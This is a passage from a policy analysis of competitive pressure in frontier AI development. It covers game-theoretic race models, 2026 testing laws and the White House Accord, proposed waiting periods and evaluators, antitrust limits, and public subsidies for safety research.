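If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the prize explains less. The threshold for a racing laboratory falls to 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the joint threshold. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent. When the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, even without a prize, discounting and the safety externality are enough to make laboratories put more than half of their computing power into research. Gan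 notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates don't assume development at full speed.

If the race lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of *κ* makes a research share of 50 percent an equilibrium. A shorter race concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so laboratories avoid more exposure by finishing quickly, and at the original value of *κ* they race as fast as they can. A fixed research share also prevents them from reacting when a rival pulls ahead or falls behind. These problems cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the basic point that a rule can raise safety effort without changing the value of a head start.

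### Publishing every finding

Immediate publication of every capability finding is one policy in the model that slows the race without limiting speed directly, because it stops any laboratory from getting ahead. All laboratories would work from the same frontier, so each one's research would bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each would therefore weigh the costs and benefits as the whole industry would. Average research falls to 0.06 percent, the same level as under coordination, compared with 0.33 percent when only the contest disappears.

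Laboratories would again have a reason to hurry if they could delay sharing their research or keep some of it private, so somebody would have to check that they held nothing back. Publishing safety methods or disclosing how much computing power goes into safety wouldn't remove that reason, because a laboratory could still get ahead in capability.

Gan leaves out that findings would also reach foreign rivals. The model covers only the danger of losing control over AI, so it omits the risk that people might use published methods to cause deliberate harm. For the most dangerous capabilities, that risk could easily outweigh the benefit of a slower race.

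### Rivals outside the rule

A rule on pace might bind only the laboratories in one country. If two of Gan's three laboratories adopted the coordinated pace while the third kept 50 percent of its computing power in research, the model's formula for total danger would give a risk of about 39 percent. If the third went as fast as it could, the risk would be about 45 percent. Both figures are far below 75 percent, so an incomplete rule would still be worth having.

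This depends on each laboratory adding its own share of the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models the danger as depending only on how far the most advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can support. If two firms start level and only one races, everyone faces the same danger as if both had raced. A safety rule that failed to cover the racing firm would therefore slow its competitors without making anyone safer. As with the models of how many rivals are dangerous, the result depends largely on whether a disaster could come from any of several systems or mainly from the most advanced one.

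Countries face a similar choice in a model by three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries each choose between a steady pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the steady country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

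(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a coordination game when *c* is larger.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 20 percent. The left-hand side is then 24. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, accelerating against a steady rival raises a country's expected payoff from 60 to 74, so both accelerate and each gets 50. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by 30, accelerating alone would reduce the expected payoff from 60 to 54, so each country prefers a steady pace as long as the other keeps to it.

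But if its rival accelerates, a country does better by accelerating too, however large *c* is. A government that slowed all its own companies would lose 24 in this example and remove none of the danger. This illustrates the objection that domestic rules give the lead to a foreign rival, but it follows from the assumption that one accelerating country is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among those that future work could change. If each accelerating country instead added half of *c*, slowing down alone would be worthwhile once *c* exceeded 48.

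In another version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn some income from AI while they wait. Suppose the danger amounts to a loss of 10 and each country has to choose one pace for the whole race. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, both can keep to a steady pace as long as this earns each at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 14. Income from ordinary AI products could therefore support restraint while AGI seems distant, but not when it seems close.

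If countries can change pace, the threat of retaliation makes restraint easier. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, countries can sustain restraint if both earn more in the meantime from steady development than from accelerating together. The threat works only if each can tell when the other has accelerated. The model's chance of AGI also stays constant from round to round. If that chance rises as the technology improves, an agreement could weaken just as the danger becomes most serious.

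### Progress that nobody can see

Companies use their newest systems internally before they release them, so a company may not know that a rival has sped up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works out when this would undermine restraint. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Two firms can keep to a safe pace if the danger from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Endless racing is also an equilibrium if the danger is at most (1 − *g*)*α*.

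In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, restraint and racing are both possible. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing immediately and 0.3396 by slowing to the safe pace until the rival catches up. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make it race.

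Safety measures can make restraint easier or harder for firms to sustain. Cutting the danger from 0.6 to 0.4 would make a given lead over safety research less harmful, but it would also put the firms below the lower limit, where they can no longer sustain restraint. Faster safety research would instead lower both limits and make restraint easier. A safety rule that gives researchers better methods for the next system may therefore ease the race more than one that only makes the present system less dangerous.

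If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, it can break the agreement, build a lead during the delay and keep that lead after the rival finds out and starts racing. With the values above and a constant danger of 0.9 beyond the safe level, keeping to the agreement is worth 0.40. Breaking it is worth about 0.34 if the rival notices at once and 0.41 if the rival takes one unit of the model's time to notice. Breaking the agreement becomes the better choice once the delay exceeds about 0.6 units. The units are arbitrary, so this threshold can't be converted into months. If the danger is below the lower limit, firms can't sustain the agreement even when they see each other's progress immediately. If it is above the upper limit, they can keep to the safe pace whatever the delay.

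Openness therefore matters most in the middle range. Tests done only before release do little to shorten the delay, since rivals would soon see the product anyway. Outside evaluators who work inside a company and follow its unreleased systems could shorten it, as the paper suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators.

Checking compliance would be harder between countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that secret systems used only inside an organisation are harder to monitor than released ones. Its suggestions include whistleblowers, spying and interviews by international authorities. A government would probably welcome whistleblowers and interviews only if its rival accepted them too.

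More knowledge can also make a race worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two states random levels of capability and let each sacrifice safety for performance, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, but in their model the better performer doesn't always win. Its advantage depends on the decisiveness of the race, *m*. At *m* = 6, a state that lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9 against an otherwise equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent.

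When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, because extra haste is unlikely to change the result, while those that are close cut safety sharply. In the main illustration, where losing is almost as bad as a disaster, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. The safest case is again complete ignorance, even of one's own capability, but no policy could arrange that for companies that test their models every day.

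Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals know each other's progress | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |
| Progress is secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: high risk |

The United States believed it was far behind in the missile race. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, accurate news of the Soviet success with Sputnik made the American government speed up a satellite programme it had given low priority. The cases show that both effects are plausible, but the researchers chose them to fit the theory, and there are other possible explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, might not have been able to build nuclear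 weapons even if they had known about its programme.

A mistaken belief, as well as a lack of information, drove the missile race. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. The paper adds that Western observers have at times overestimated Chinese AI, and recommends that a government AGI project put serious effort into finding out how close its rivals are. Correcting an exaggerated fear should usually ease the pressure, but it could intensify the race if a rival thought to be far ahead turned out to be close behind.

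Developers can race harder when they learn that a rival is strong, even though evidence of the rival's restraint would ease the pressure on them. An inspector who reported only whether each developer had followed the rule, and nothing else about its models, might provide most of the reassurance with less temptation to speed up.

### Technology in return for restraint

A country that is behind has little reason to accept a rule that keeps it there. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine whether the leading country could share some of its discoveries if the one behind agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons help other states with civilian nuclear power if those states agree not to build weapons.

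Sharing technology can persuade a laggard to stop racing when payments cannot. If the leader paid a single sum, the laggard could take it and keep racing. If the leader promised regular payments, it would have no reason to continue them once the laggard could no longer catch up, and the laggard would foresee this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. Sharing also prevents duplicate research and helps the laggard avoid the leader's mistakes. Stafford and Trager find that such agreements can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

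When being first brings large rewards, the leader and the laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is far behind poses too little threat to make the leader share anything, and one that is very close presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. A government that waited until its lead was overwhelming might therefore have no reason left to offer a bargain, while its rival still had reasons to take risks.

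Stafford and Trager point out that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They accept that alliances also contributed to this, and that some critics think civilian assistance helped weapons technology to spread. That worry is greater for AI, because a nuclear power station is visibly different from a bomb, while a method that improves a medical model may also improve one that can design weapons. The bargain would work best for discoveries that are valuable in ordinary products and add little to the most dangerous systems, but it isn't clear how many such discoveries a leading developer could offer.

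## Testing rules and accords in 2026, and whom they favour

By December 2026, the main American and European rules for frontier developers covered testing and disclosure but did not limit how fast a company could build more capable models. Whether such rules ease the pressure to race depends on whom they bind, when they apply, who runs the tests, what happens when a model fails, and whether they slow everyone down.

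### How the details affect the race

A rule reassures a developer only about the rivals it covers. If two of three close rivals have to spend two months on tests, the third gains two months on them. Leaving out small companies does less harm than leaving out a foreign company close to the frontier, because a developer with almost no chance of winning gives the leaders little reason to hurry.

A rule that applies only before release delays sales, but the developer can still use its newest model internally, including for research on the next one. It could therefore keep competing during a three-month review. Requirements that apply during training also affect this internal work, though outsiders find compliance with them harder to check.

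A company that tests its own models can choose easy tests, and an auditor paid by the company has some reason to be lenient. Rivals that distrust the results won't slow down because of them. Tests by a government body, or by auditors the company cannot choose, are more reassuring.

Some testing rules attach no consequence to a bad test result, although bad publicity may still deter a company from releasing the model. Requiring developers to publish a safety policy has a similar limitation, because each developer can write a weak one. If the law also punishes broken promises, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising little.

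Even a test with a strict pass mark rewards the first company to pass it, as the quality standard in Qi's model did. A rule makes rushing less useful only if it limits speed directly or makes the leading company wait.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | Who tests | If a model fails | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers selling such models in the EU; the law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training calculations | Throughout the model's life | The developer; the EU's AI Office can also run tests | The European Commission can demand fixes, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market | None |
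| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Before release, with some reporting on internal use | The developer, under its own published policy | No pass mark; fines for breaking the policy or failing to report | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | The developer, under its own published policy | No pass mark; fines for violations | None |
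| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Developers that volunteer | Before and after release | A private body that the state approves | The developer can lose its certificate and the legal protection attached to it | None |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | During training and deployment | The company and an outside auditor or evaluator | The company should fix the problem; no penalty | None |

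The European duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The United States has no comparable federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

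The European law gives regulators the most power over a dangerous model. Its fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for the same company. But the Commission can block a model only within the European Union. A company that thinks the race will be won in the United States may accept a late European launch.

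New York weakened its AI safety law before it took effect. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and the amended law relies instead on published policies and incident reports.

SB 53 makes a company's promises more believable because the state can fine it for breaking its own policy, but the threat of a fine also gives the company a reason to make only modest legal promises. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and sees this as one submission for the law and another "for real". A more innocent explanation is that a company may want to revise its voluntary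 policy without risking a fine each time. Under either explanation, the law binds Anthropic to its SB 53 framework.

Under SB 813, developers could instead ask a private body to certify them, and certification would give them a defence in some lawsuits. This makes being careful less of a disadvantage. But if developers can choose among several certifiers, the certifiers may compete by being easy to satisfy, and the pressure to cut corners could move from the developers to them.

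### What the accord requires

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

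The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's terms. Each company promises internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports. The text adds that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

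The accord has two advantages over a test before release: it applies during training, and it includes several of the closest American rivals. But the auditors report to the company's own board, so a competitor may learn nothing from an audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the signatories will meet regularly to set standards.

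In December the signatories agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each is also to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for a board review by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are any standards for them to check. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still called the accord nonbinding after the meeting, so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment but no fine.

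Under the administration's second voluntary arrangement, set out in an executive order of June 2026, the federal government can vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release, Newsday reported. The 30-day limit is shorter than the 90 days allowed in an earlier draft but longer than the 14 that some industry officials wanted, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

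The bargaining suggests that at least some companies expected government access to slow them down. A month's delay matters less to a company if its rivals accept it too, but a voluntary scheme can't guarantee that they will. The arrangement was also hard for outsiders to judge. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

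### Whether the rules have changed anything yet

No public evidence shows that any of these rules has made a frontier developer test for longer or release a model later. Companies did delay training and releases in 2026, but they attributed the delays to incidents or to their own concerns about safety and security. Companies have also published documents in response to the laws, such as Anthropic's framework for SB 53, but these may describe what a company was already doing rather than new tests.

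The accord did not bring an obvious slowdown either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, all within two months of signing. The releases show that a signatory could still launch models in quick succession. They don't prove that the accord had no effect, because Google might have tested those models less without it.

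Regulation can change where a company releases a product without affecting competition between AI developers. In 2024, Apple held back several AI features in the European Union and blamed the bloc's competition rules. A developer could do the same under the AI Act while continuing to work on its next model elsewhere. A late European launch would therefore be weak evidence of any change in competitive pressure.

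The start of the RAISE Act won't provide a clean test. Most of the companies it covers already have to follow SB 53, so their testing may hardly change on 1 January even if the two laws together have a large effect. The accord's auditors could supply better evidence if they published how long each company tested its models before and after the audits began. The same figures from a company that didn't sign would also help.

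### What the developers ask for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five companies. The companies disagree most about whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

| Company | Who would check the models | Could a regulator stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency, with outside assessors assigned at random | Yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe |
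| OpenAI | An existing federal testing centre, plus independent audits | Its proposal doesn't address this |
| Google | A new industry-funded body under government supervision, plus yearly audits | No general power to block; developers certify themselves |
| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A new regulator | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | The government, with access to partly trained models | No review before release |

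Meta objects that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Under its proposal, officials would learn about a model earlier but couldn't use that knowledge to hold the model back. Google's auditors would at first focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process, so companies would still have a reason to make that process undemanding.

Google's plan resembles a proposal that Demis Hassabis made in July 2026. He called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before public release. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, the three companies are considering a self-regulatory body based on this idea. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the body could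 hire technical experts and afford large-scale tests.

The comparison with FINRA leaves out that brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and that it can fine or expel them. An AI standards body with voluntary membership could not compel a company to join or punish one that stayed out. It would also depend on fees from a handful of members, any of which could threaten to leave after failing a test. A law that made membership compulsory would remove much of that threat and give each member more assurance that the others were held to the same standards.

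In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that, besides testing their models, companies should improve them more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he says, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

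The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's; the Los Angeles Times describes teams with offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished products. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators' reports could show rivals that a company is holding back, which would ease the pressure to race as long as the reports revealed nothing about its progress.

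Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi says that neither they nor those at other companies have received the full access that "employee-like" suggests. Companies want to protect their intellectual property, which is understandable if the same organisation sends staff to several competitors. But an evaluator who can't see the newest internal model can't confirm that the company has slowed down. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution argues in the Los Angeles Times that independent auditing is a voluntary measure under the companies' control until they settle and publish their commitments.

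Amodei ranks possible agreements between countries by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on all frontier development would be hardest. The easiest agreements would barely reduce a developer's reason to hurry. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic" for now. She suggested that governments make companies more responsible for the risks and limit data centres' access to electricity and water.

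*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that competition can reward caution, which Amodei calls a race to the top. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the terms of Askell and colleagues, this means a developer loses less by being careful when its competitors are not. Amodei concedes that the effect works best for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He still wants legislation, because he does not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.

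### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the November essay's five principles for a law: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. The waiting period and the thresholds would affect how fast companies develop models.

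Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its newest frontier models to work on future ones, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

As a simplified example of what such a rule could do, suppose a new model takes six months of work at today's research speed, and each completed model doubles research speed once researchers can use it. The table shows when a company finishes each model, in months from the start, counting 14 days as half a month and 90 days as three months.

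| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 9.25 | 10.5 |
| Third | 10.5 | 11 | 13.5 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 12 | 15 |

With a 90-day wait, the company works on the second model at the old speed for three months and completes half the work. It completes the other half in six weeks at double speed. The delay grows with each generation, because a fixed wait becomes longer relative to development time as research speeds up. The rule delays the fourth model by almost four months.

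A waiting period also makes a head start less valuable. If a rival is always one month behind and there is no wait, the leader finishes its fourth model when the rival has finished only two. With a 90-day wait, the rival has finished three by then. A waiting period that binds both companies could therefore reduce the decisiveness of the race, which ordinary testing rules do not affect.

The example depends heavily on the doubling. If new models speed up research only slightly, the wait changes little. A company could also describe capability research as safety work, and an inspector would need to monitor the company's internal use of AI closely to detect this.

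Foreign developers are another difficulty. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the rule bound only American companies, a delay of almost four months would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. He would also keep restrictions on chip exports to China, which might offset some of the loss by slowing Chinese developers.

Some critics consider the plan far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Elon Musk supported Amodei's call in September but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would prevent some misuse, but companies would still compete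 to develop more capable AI internally.

### Whether common standards protect the leaders

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. He argues that under Amodei's plan, a few powerful companies in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance.

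The simplest worry is that fixed compliance costs favour large developers. Suppose auditors, lawyers and reports cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million, so only the smaller company might leave the market because of the rule.

Size thresholds remove much of this problem. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the smaller company in the example would avoid most of the cost. For a company at the threshold, $20 million would be 4 percent of revenue, a burden but probably a small one next to the cost of training a frontier model. A threshold may also lead a company just below it to put off growing or sell itself to a larger rival. Duties that increase gradually with size would reduce that incentive.

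Another form of the objection remains even when thresholds exempt newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker that rules aimed only at frontier laboratories let the incumbents write the rules and "close the club behind them". A newcomer that is exempt today has to meet those rules once it becomes a serious competitor. If the incumbents designed the tests around their own methods, a company with a different approach could fail even if its model were just as safe.

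The same suspicion exists between countries. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". The charge has some basis, because Amodei wants America and its allies to stay ahead. It also shows why those behind may not accept a common standard written by the leaders.

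Keeping rivals out clearly harms customers and newcomers, but it could either raise or lower the competitive pressure on the developers that remain. If a rule drove out one of three laboratories, the other two would slow down considerably in Gan's main case but become more reckless in Polborn's model.

It could also make winning more valuable, if incumbents expect the rules to shield them from later challengers. If this raised the prize in the two-developer example from 100 to 150 while Fast remained lawful, the gain from choosing Fast would rise from 22 to 33. A company might also rush to reach the frontier in time to help write the rules. Standards that newcomers can influence and meet at reasonable cost would weaken both incentives.

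Some measures favour followers. In the waiting-period example, the rival one month behind stays closer to the leader with the rule than without it. Assigning assessors at random would also make it harder for a large company to cultivate a friendly auditor. Whom a standard protects therefore depends on the specific rule, and a developer's support for "regulation" in general is weak evidence of whom a given rule would protect.

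### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law limits what the companies can arrange among themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Gomez opposes letting a small group of companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Sam Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption before addressing safety.

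Altman's position and Amodei's are compatible because they concern different kinds of cooperation. A company can admit evaluators, publish safety research or report incidents without agreeing with its rivals to produce less. American courts usually weigh the benefits of joint technical standards against the harm to competition. They are far more hostile to agreements among competitors to restrict output, and they could see a promise by several laboratories to train fewer or weaker models as such an agreement.

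A good safety reason might not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because a general claim that competition is harmful contradicts the purpose of antitrust law. Laboratories that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

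Companies can also break the law by using joint standards against a rival. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit filled a standards meeting with their supporters to vote down a competing plastic product. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable. A standards body for AI would be safer from such abuse if smaller developers, outside experts and the public had votes, and if each company still decided its own release dates.

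Congress could set a waiting period itself, and companies could then obey it without any agreement with one another. They may also lobby together for such a law. They would need an exemption mainly to negotiate the limit privately or to start before Congress acts. Amodei wants to start early because legislation is slow and AI is advancing quickly. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says companies should work on voluntary standards in parallel with legislation. A narrow exemption with an expiry date and a government official present at the talks would meet part of that need, but the participants would still have an advantage over anyone who wasn't invited.

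### Why companies support a rule and what it does

Some people read Amodei's proposals as marketing before Anthropic's share sale. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has suggested that the warnings about AI are part of a coordinated campaign. The critics have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to the companies that are racing and Cohere competes with the laboratories that Gomez accuses. Neither side's motives show whether a particular rule would work.

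The theory predicts that sincere supporters of a rule also act out of self-interest. In the two-developer example, both companies earn 40 when they race and 50 when a ban on Fast binds both. If complying costs each company 6, each still gains 4 from the rule. A small outsider that expected to earn 5 might leave the market because it couldn't afford the 6. The two companies would support the rule even if the outsider stayed, but someone who saw only their support and the outsider's exit could easily conclude that they wanted to drive the outsider away.

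This fits the model by Laufer and colleagues, in which adequate minimum standards can benefit companies by making their promises to each other believable. The model does not show that real companies have this motive, and harm to newcomers does not prove that the supporters intended it.

The details of the rules a company asks for are better evidence of its motive. A company that mainly wants to end the race with its closest rivals should accept a generous threshold that exempts small developers, since it loses little by it, while a company that wants to keep challengers out has reason to resist one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which has such a threshold, and now asks for an agency that could block its own models. Both choices count against the simplest version of the cartel charge. They are weaker evidence about standards Anthropic might help write later, when its most likely challengers would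 be large enough to be covered.

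## Public money for safety research and computing

Governments can also spend money to make careful development cheaper or more rewarding. They can fund research that every developer can use, pay developers for acting safely, or subsidize computing power.

Shared research lowers the safety tax but doesn't change the stakes, since the winner still gets the whole prize. In the two-developer example, shared research eases the race if it lets Careful developers finish sooner, but intensifies the race if it only makes rushing less dangerous.

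A government can pay developers to be careful. If it paid each Careful developer slightly more than 22, both would choose Careful whatever they expected the other to do. The payments would total more than 44, when the prize itself is worth 100, while a fine that deterred both developers would cost little beyond the inspections. But a government can offer money to a foreign company that it has no power to fine. The payments could also be much smaller if research had already reduced the advantage of haste. If Fast beat Careful 60 percent of the time instead of 80, slightly more than 4 each would be enough.

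Cheaper computing lowers the cost of both safety and capability work, and it may also help new competitors enter, so its effect on safety is harder to predict.

### When cheaper computing lowers safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power at a price *r* and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that puts *x* units into performance and *y* into safety achieves

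*P* = *B* × *x*^β and *S* = *A* × *y*^α ÷ *P*^θ.

*P* is the performance of the developer's system, and *S* is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so *S* = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure the productivity of the developer's safety and performance work, while α and β measure how quickly the results of each grow with computing power. The safety tax depends on θ. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

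A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 if nobody causes a disaster, which has probability *σ*, and every developer loses *d* if somebody does. The expected payoff is

*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*).

When two developers are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely if

θ > α ÷ β,

and less likely if θ is below that value. To see why, suppose both developers multiply their computing power by *c* in each use. The extra safety work multiplies the odds of safety by *c*^α, but the extra performance divides them by *c*^(θβ). If θβ is larger than α, the second effect wins and the system becomes more dangerous.

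The table shows that if α and β are both one half and each developer uses four times as much computing power for both purposes, performance doubles in every case.

| θ | Chance that one developer avoids a disaster | Chance that either causes one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 90% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 14% |
| 1 | 90% | 19% |
| 2 | 82% | 33% |

Developers would also divide their computing power differently, which would make these changes smaller but not reverse them. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the number of firms determined whether extra resources were dangerous. The model here always has two firms, and the danger depends on the technology.

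Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that results on some safety tests improve steadily with computing power, but those tests measured the behaviour of language models from 2021 and 2022, so they are weak evidence about systems capable enough to escape control.

The model's discount applies to all computing, and the paper leaves to future work any discount that depends on a developer promising a level of safety. The model's equations also give the effect of a discount on safety computing alone. In the θ = 1 case with a 19 percent chance of disaster and a disaster that costs each developer as much as the prize is worth, halving the price of all computing leaves the risk at 19 percent. Halving only the price of safety computing cuts it to about 16 percent, for roughly half the public money.

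The government would have to prevent developers from using the subsidized machines for capability research. It would also have to avoid paying for safety work that they were going to do anyway. If it gave a developer a fixed number of machines for safety, and the developer had planned to buy more than that, the developer could buy fewer and keep the savings without doing any more safety work.

### Backing one developer

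If *d* is greater than zero, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. As that developer's price approaches zero and its rival's stays the same, *σ* approaches 1. The favoured developer can win easily while still doing a great deal of safety work. The rival has almost no chance of winning, so it gains little by building a powerful system, and it would still suffer from a disaster. Unless *θ* is low, a smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely, because the favoured developer uses its cheaper machines to compete harder.

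Jensen and colleagues note that the result may not hold if developers value performance for its own sake. A company that would earn more from a stronger model even without a rival has a reason to keep improving performance after it has won. That seems likely for AI, so even a very large subsidy might not make the favoured company careful.

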